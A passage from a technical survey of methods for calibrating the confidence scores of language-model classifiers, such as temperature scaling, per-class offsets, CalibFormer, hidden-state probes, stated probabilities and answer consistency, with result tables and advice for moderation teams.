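Removing a model's lean toward certain labels also helps only if the model has one. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, a 2026 paper, compared models' distributions over emotion labels with people's. Subtracting each label's average excess reduced the distance between the two distributions by 9.5% for a GPT model and 11.3% for a Llama model, both of which had strong leans. For Qwen3-8B, which was more balanced, the correction could increase the distance. When Dhar and colleagues tried a method that estimates the prior from the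 examples in the prompt, Phi-4-mini's average ECE rose from 25.7% to 27.8%.

### Fitting a temperature, an offset or both

With T for the temperature, the formula for temperature scaling is:

score(l) = exp(z(l) / T) / Σ exp(z(k) / T), where the sum runs over the label tokens k.

The user tries different values of the temperature T on labelled examples and keeps the one that gives the lowest cross-entropy. If every example had a d of 5 or −5 and the model were right on 84% of them, the best T would be about 3, because that turns a confidence of 0.993 into 0.84.

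*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, a 2026 study, applied temperature scaling to the renormalised probabilities of "Yes" and "No" when models judged whether one thing directly causes another. The researchers rescaled the stored logits without running the models again. Higher temperatures lowered both the ECE and the Brier score of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, so its original scores were too extreme. Qwen2.5-72B started with a lower ECE and changed less. Rescaling did not change the predicted answers, so it corrected no errors.

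*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) warns that a fitted temperature generalises poorly to other datasets. This is to be expected if the right temperature depends on accuracy. A d of 5 needs a temperature of about 3 when the model is right 84% of the time, but about 12 when it is right 60% of the time.

An affine map adds an offset for each class:

log corrected score(l) = a × log score(l) + b(l) + constant,

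where the constant makes the corrected scores sum to 1. Minimising cross-entropy on labelled examples sets a and all the offsets together. For two classes this is Platt scaling, a form of logistic regression. A more flexible version, vector scaling, also gives each class its own multiplier.

Isotonic regression is even more flexible, because it can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises, so it needs more labelled data than temperature scaling does. It gave the best results of the three corrections in the emotion study, which had 2,000 texts. When Dhar and colleagues fitted it to the 5 to 15 examples in a prompt, the average ECE was 11.1%, much higher than with temperature scaling in their main tests.

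### Lean and sharpness in five classification tasks

Estienne and colleagues tested these corrections in 2026 on two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the models' results before any correction. A model that always reported how common each class is would have a cross-entropy of 1, and a model that always chose the most common class would have an error rate of 1.

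| Task | Classes | Llama cross-entropy | Llama errors | Qwen cross-entropy | Qwen errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| News stories | 4 | 1.49 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 14 | 2.01 | 0.58 | 2.22 | 0.39 |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 1.09 | 0.61 | 1.82 | 0.80 |
| Bank customers' questions | 77 | 2.24 | 0.88 | 3.62 | 0.86 |

Llama's decisions were better than chance but its scores were mostly poor, which matches the pattern described earlier. Qwen is seven times larger, yet its scores were worse than Llama's on the three tasks with the most classes.

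Temperature scaling alone was often ineffective. Adding an offset for each class brought large gains, and using both did better still. Estienne and colleagues conclude that much of the error comes from a mismatch between the class frequencies implied by the model's scores and those in the task. If a model picks "Sports" far too often, an offset can lower the score for "Sports" specifically, whereas a higher temperature makes the model less confident in all its answers, including the correct ones.

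Some of that mismatch may come from label length bias. An offset would also correct this bias, as long as a given label loses about the same proportion of its score on every text.

They also fine-tuned the models on between 32 and 2,464 labelled texts using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. This usually improved decisions and scores more than recalibration did, but the fine-tuned models were overconfident on new texts. A model can learn to give the correct label a probability near 1 on its training texts, then give equally high probabilities on new texts, where its chosen label is correct less often.

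Fitting a temperature to the same training texts doesn't help, because the model is already calibrated on them and the best temperature is 1. Setting some texts aside for the temperature leaves fewer for fine-tuning. Their recipe avoids both problems with three stages of training:

1. Fine-tune the model on 70% of the labelled texts.
2. Fit a temperature to that model's scores on the other 30%.
3. Fine-tune the original model again on all the texts, and apply the temperature from stage 2 to its scores.

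The recipe assumes that the final model is about as overconfident as the one trained on 70% of the texts. That seems to hold well enough, since the recipe matched or beat fine-tuning alone on both measures across the datasets and training sizes. After fine-tuning, a temperature worked better than an affine map, which suggests that fine-tuning had removed the lean toward particular labels and left only the overconfidence.

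### Using the examples in the prompt

Many prompts contain labelled examples. As a model reads such a prompt, one can compare its label probabilities just before each example's answer with the answer itself. CalibFormer, which Dhar and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses these comparisons to estimate how far to trust the model on the new input.

CalibFormer is a small neural network with 0.61 million parameters. At each position it receives the model's two highest label probabilities and, for the previous example, whether the model was right, the probability it gave to the correct label, and the squared error. It outputs the probability that the model's prediction is correct. The program then finds the temperature that gives the top label this probability and applies it to all the labels.

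None of these inputs depend on the task's subject, so the researchers could train CalibFormer once and reuse it. They trained it on three models and ten tasks, then tested it on four other models and new tasks. The table shows average smoothed ECE and includes, for comparison, the better of two methods that fit a temperature to the prompt's examples.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Uncorrected | Temperature | CalibFormer |
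|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | random | 25.7% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | similar to the input | 18.3% | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | random | 20.9% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | random | 10.2% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | random | 12.2% | 6.7% | 4.5% |

Simple temperature scaling provides most of the improvement. With random examples on Phi-4-mini, it accounts for 16.6 of the 18.5 points that CalibFormer removes. CalibFormer does better on all the averages, but not on every dataset. On a set of harmful prompts, for example, Phi-4-mini's ECE fell from 46.5% to 9.3% with CalibFormer and to 8.1% with temperature scaling. CalibFormer can also slightly worsen the calibration of a model that is already well calibrated, as it did for Qwen on one set of product reviews.

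The Brier score, averaged over the three open models, also improved, from 0.432 to 0.381.

Gundem and colleagues put some of the prompt's examples in a shorter prompt, have the model classify the others, and fit a multiplier and an offset for each class to the results. A multiplier can be negative, which reverses the model's preference between two classes. They limit how far the fitted values can move, because fitting to a handful of examples could easily produce a reversal by chance. On film reviews with five levels of sentiment, the method raised the accuracy of a Qwen model from 24% to 44%. Their main results are F1 scores, which don't show whether calibration improved.

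### Classifying from hidden states

One can also stop using label tokens altogether. Before a language model computes its logits, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. It gets each token's logit by multiplying the hidden state by a fixed vector for that token. With h for the hidden state and u for a token's vector,

d = (u(toxic) − u(safe)) · h.

A two-label score therefore measures the hidden state along only one direction, which depends on the label words. Temperature and offsets rescale and shift the measurement, but they can't change the direction. With labelled examples, one can fit a better direction.

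Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2025) use perhaps the simplest version in *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*. They average the hidden states of 16 labelled examples per class and assign each new text to the class with the nearest average. Across six models and ten datasets, this improved F1 by roughly 20% over the strongest alternative. The same procedure did worse when applied to the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, which suggests that the hidden state holds useful information that is harder to extract from the output probabilities.

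These results concern decisions, not calibration, and a distance to an average isn't a probability. Logistic regression on the hidden state does give a probability:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))), where w and b come from labelled examples.

Such a classifier, often called a linear probe, can still overfit. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on 600 examples to predict whether a model's answers were correct. In every subject tested, linear probes were better calibrated than neural networks with one or two hidden layers.

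Probes require access to the model's internals, so in practice only developers and users of open models can use them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests them as an alternative to using a language model as the classifier.

### Asking the model for a number

Instead of using label probabilities, one can ask the model to write a probability as a number. Cruz and colleagues tried this on their census task by asking for the probability that a person earned more than $50,000. They started the reply with "0." and took the most probable digit at each of the next two positions.

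| Model | ECE, label score | ECE, stated number | AUROC, label score | AUROC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, tuned | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Yi 34B, tuned | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2B, tuned | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

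GPT-4o mini's calibration improved greatly and its Brier score fell from 0.24 to 0.16, but its ranking became slightly worse. ECE and the Brier score improved in eight of the nine tuned models, with Yi 34B as the exception. Results for the base models were mixed. The smallest Gemma's ECE more than halved, but its ranking fell to chance level.

Müller and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about stated confidence on scientific questions. They asked instruction-tuned and reasoning models to write long answers and then to state how likely each answer was to be correct. The models mostly repeated a few high numbers, which were unrelated to accuracy in the instruction-tuned models. OpenAI's gpt-oss models did somewhat better on the hardest questions.

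Several differences between the studies could explain this, though neither study tested them separately. The most important is probably what the number refers to. In the census task, the model estimates how common high incomes are among people of a certain kind, a fact its training text may cover. A scientific question has one correct answer, so the model has to estimate its own reliability. In Müller and colleagues' experiment, the model had also written a long argument for its answer before giving the number, while in the census task it had written nothing. Finally, GPT-4o mini's baseline label scores were poor enough to leave a lot of room for improvement.

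Moderation resembles both tasks in part, because the model can be asked about a population ("What share of annotators would call this comment toxic?") or about itself ("How sure are you that your label is right?"). The census result gives some reason to prefer the question about annotators, but only a test on labelled comments could show whether it works better.

Comparisons of stated confidence with token probabilities also depend on how researchers read the probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the prompt in which they measured the answer's token probability. They averaged over five models and four question sets:

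| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranked answers better than token probability with one prompt and worse with the other. Token probability had almost the same average ECE with both prompts, but it was mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. These are probabilities of short written answers, not renormalised label scores, so the figures may not carry over to classification.

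Language also makes a difference. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability on exam questions. In African languages, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.561 and token probability had an ECE of 0.429, while in English the two were about equal. Model size may also matter, since *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

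### A direct comparison on classification

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared several sources of confidence on four classification datasets. The table shows averages for Qwen3-32B. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions, and cost is relative to predicting a label alone.

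| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 1.0× |
| Raw label probability | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0× |
| Stated number | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7× |
| Stated number, weighted by digit probabilities | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7× |
| Two guesses with stated probabilities | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3× |
| Agreement between four answers | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0× |
| Average of four stated numbers | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8× |

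Stated numbers did better than label probabilities on both measures, but none of the methods did well. Random numbers had a lower ECE than every method except the two guesses.

The confidence numbers that models state also take very few values. On film reviews, Qwen used only eight, and more than half of its predictions had a stated confidence of exactly 95%. A team therefore has few places to put a threshold. One threshold sets aside 23.6% of the reviews and gives 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach at least 98%, the team would have to move to the next threshold, which sets aside 39.7%.

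Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore use the probabilities of the digits. Instead of taking "95" at face value, they average over all the digits the model could have written in each place:

confidence in % = Σ 10 × digit × P(digit in the tens place) + Σ digit × P(digit in the units place).

On the film reviews, this gave 630 distinct values, and a team could reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of the reviews. The method needs token probabilities, so it can't be used through an interface that returns only text.

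Stated probabilities can also be recalibrated. In *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) asked three models for a probability for every class, took the logarithms, and applied temperature scaling. Taking logarithms first is essential because the softmax in temperature scaling treats its inputs as logits. Applying softmax directly to stated probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 gives 0.73 and 0.27, since the two inputs differ by only 0.98.

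On texts with six possible emotions, this lowered Mixtral's ECE from 16.9% to 4.9% and improved its cross-entropy. On the same task, Claude 3's ECE fell from 7.8% to 3.9%, but its cross-entropy rose from 2.11 to 2.30, so its scores became worse by the stricter measure.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Answer consistency measures confidence in an answer as the share of repeated runs that reach it. Of the four methods Müller and colleagues tested on long answers, only answer consistency, with ten sampled answers per prompt, was well calibrated. In the comparison by Merdjanovska and colleagues, agreement between runs had the worst AUROC and ECE of any method except random numbers, which had a worse AUROC.

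The number of samples explains part of the difference. With four samples, the share of answers giving a label can only be a multiple of 25%, and even ten samples give a rough estimate. If a model would answer "toxic" in 60% of runs, the share in ten runs is typically off by about 15 percentage points.

The source of variation between runs probably matters more. If a model replies with a bare label, and the software samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, the share of "toxic" among many replies approaches the probability that the software could have read directly. If that probability is 0.99, four samples will all be "toxic" 96% of the time. Repeating the question takes more computation and gives a noisier estimate of the same overconfident score.

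When the model reasons before giving a label, averaging over repeated runs takes in different lines of reasoning, while a single label score reflects only one. This helps only if the runs reach different conclusions, which they rarely did in the reasoning safety classifier that Na studied.

Müller and colleagues list three conditions that undermine the method:

- The model makes the same mistake every time. If it always misses a certain kind of sarcasm, ten wrong answers agree.
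- The question has several reasonable readings, so answers differ even though none of them is a mistake.
- The program groups the answers wrongly, by merging different ones or splitting equivalent ones.

Fixed labels largely avoid the grouping problem. Ambiguity is harder to avoid in moderation, where people often disagree about what counts as toxic.

### Data, access and cost

| Method | Labelled data | Access needed | Extra cost per case | Main effect |
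|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by a prior | none, but class shares help | label probabilities | negligible | removes a lean |
| Temperature scaling | a small set | label probabilities | negligible | reduces sharpness |
| Affine map | more, especially with many classes | label probabilities | negligible | does both |
| Fine-tuning, then a temperature | dozens to thousands | model weights | negligible after training | also improves decisions |
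| CalibFormer | examples in the prompt | label probabilities for each example | small | adjusts confidence to the prompt |
| Hidden-state classifier | 16 per class in Cho and colleagues' test | hidden states | small | replaces the label tokens |
| Stated number | none | text only | about 1.7× | depends on the model and question |
| Answer consistency | none | text only | 4 to 10 runs | averages over lines of reasoning |

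A team's access to the model is often the first limit on which methods it can use. If a commercial model returns only text, the team can ask it to state its confidence as a number or ask the same question several times, and can recalibrate either result if it has labelled comments. If the team has label probabilities and a few dozen labelled comments, it can fit an affine map, which has only two parameters for two classes and adds almost no computation when the classifier runs.

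A correction that depends only on the score can't distinguish between examples with the same score. If a classifier gives 0.99 to every comment it calls toxic, the team needs another source of information, such as hidden states or varied lines of reasoning, to decide which of those comments to check.

A fitted correction also depends on the conditions in which the team collected its labels. Estienne and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where the prompt and the kind of text stay the same, and expect worse scores if, for instance, someone later adds examples to the prompt. A moderation team that rewrites its prompt should fit the correction again, using comments drawn from all its traffic. If it uses only comments that the old classifier flagged, the offset will reflect a much higher share of toxic comments than the full traffic contains.
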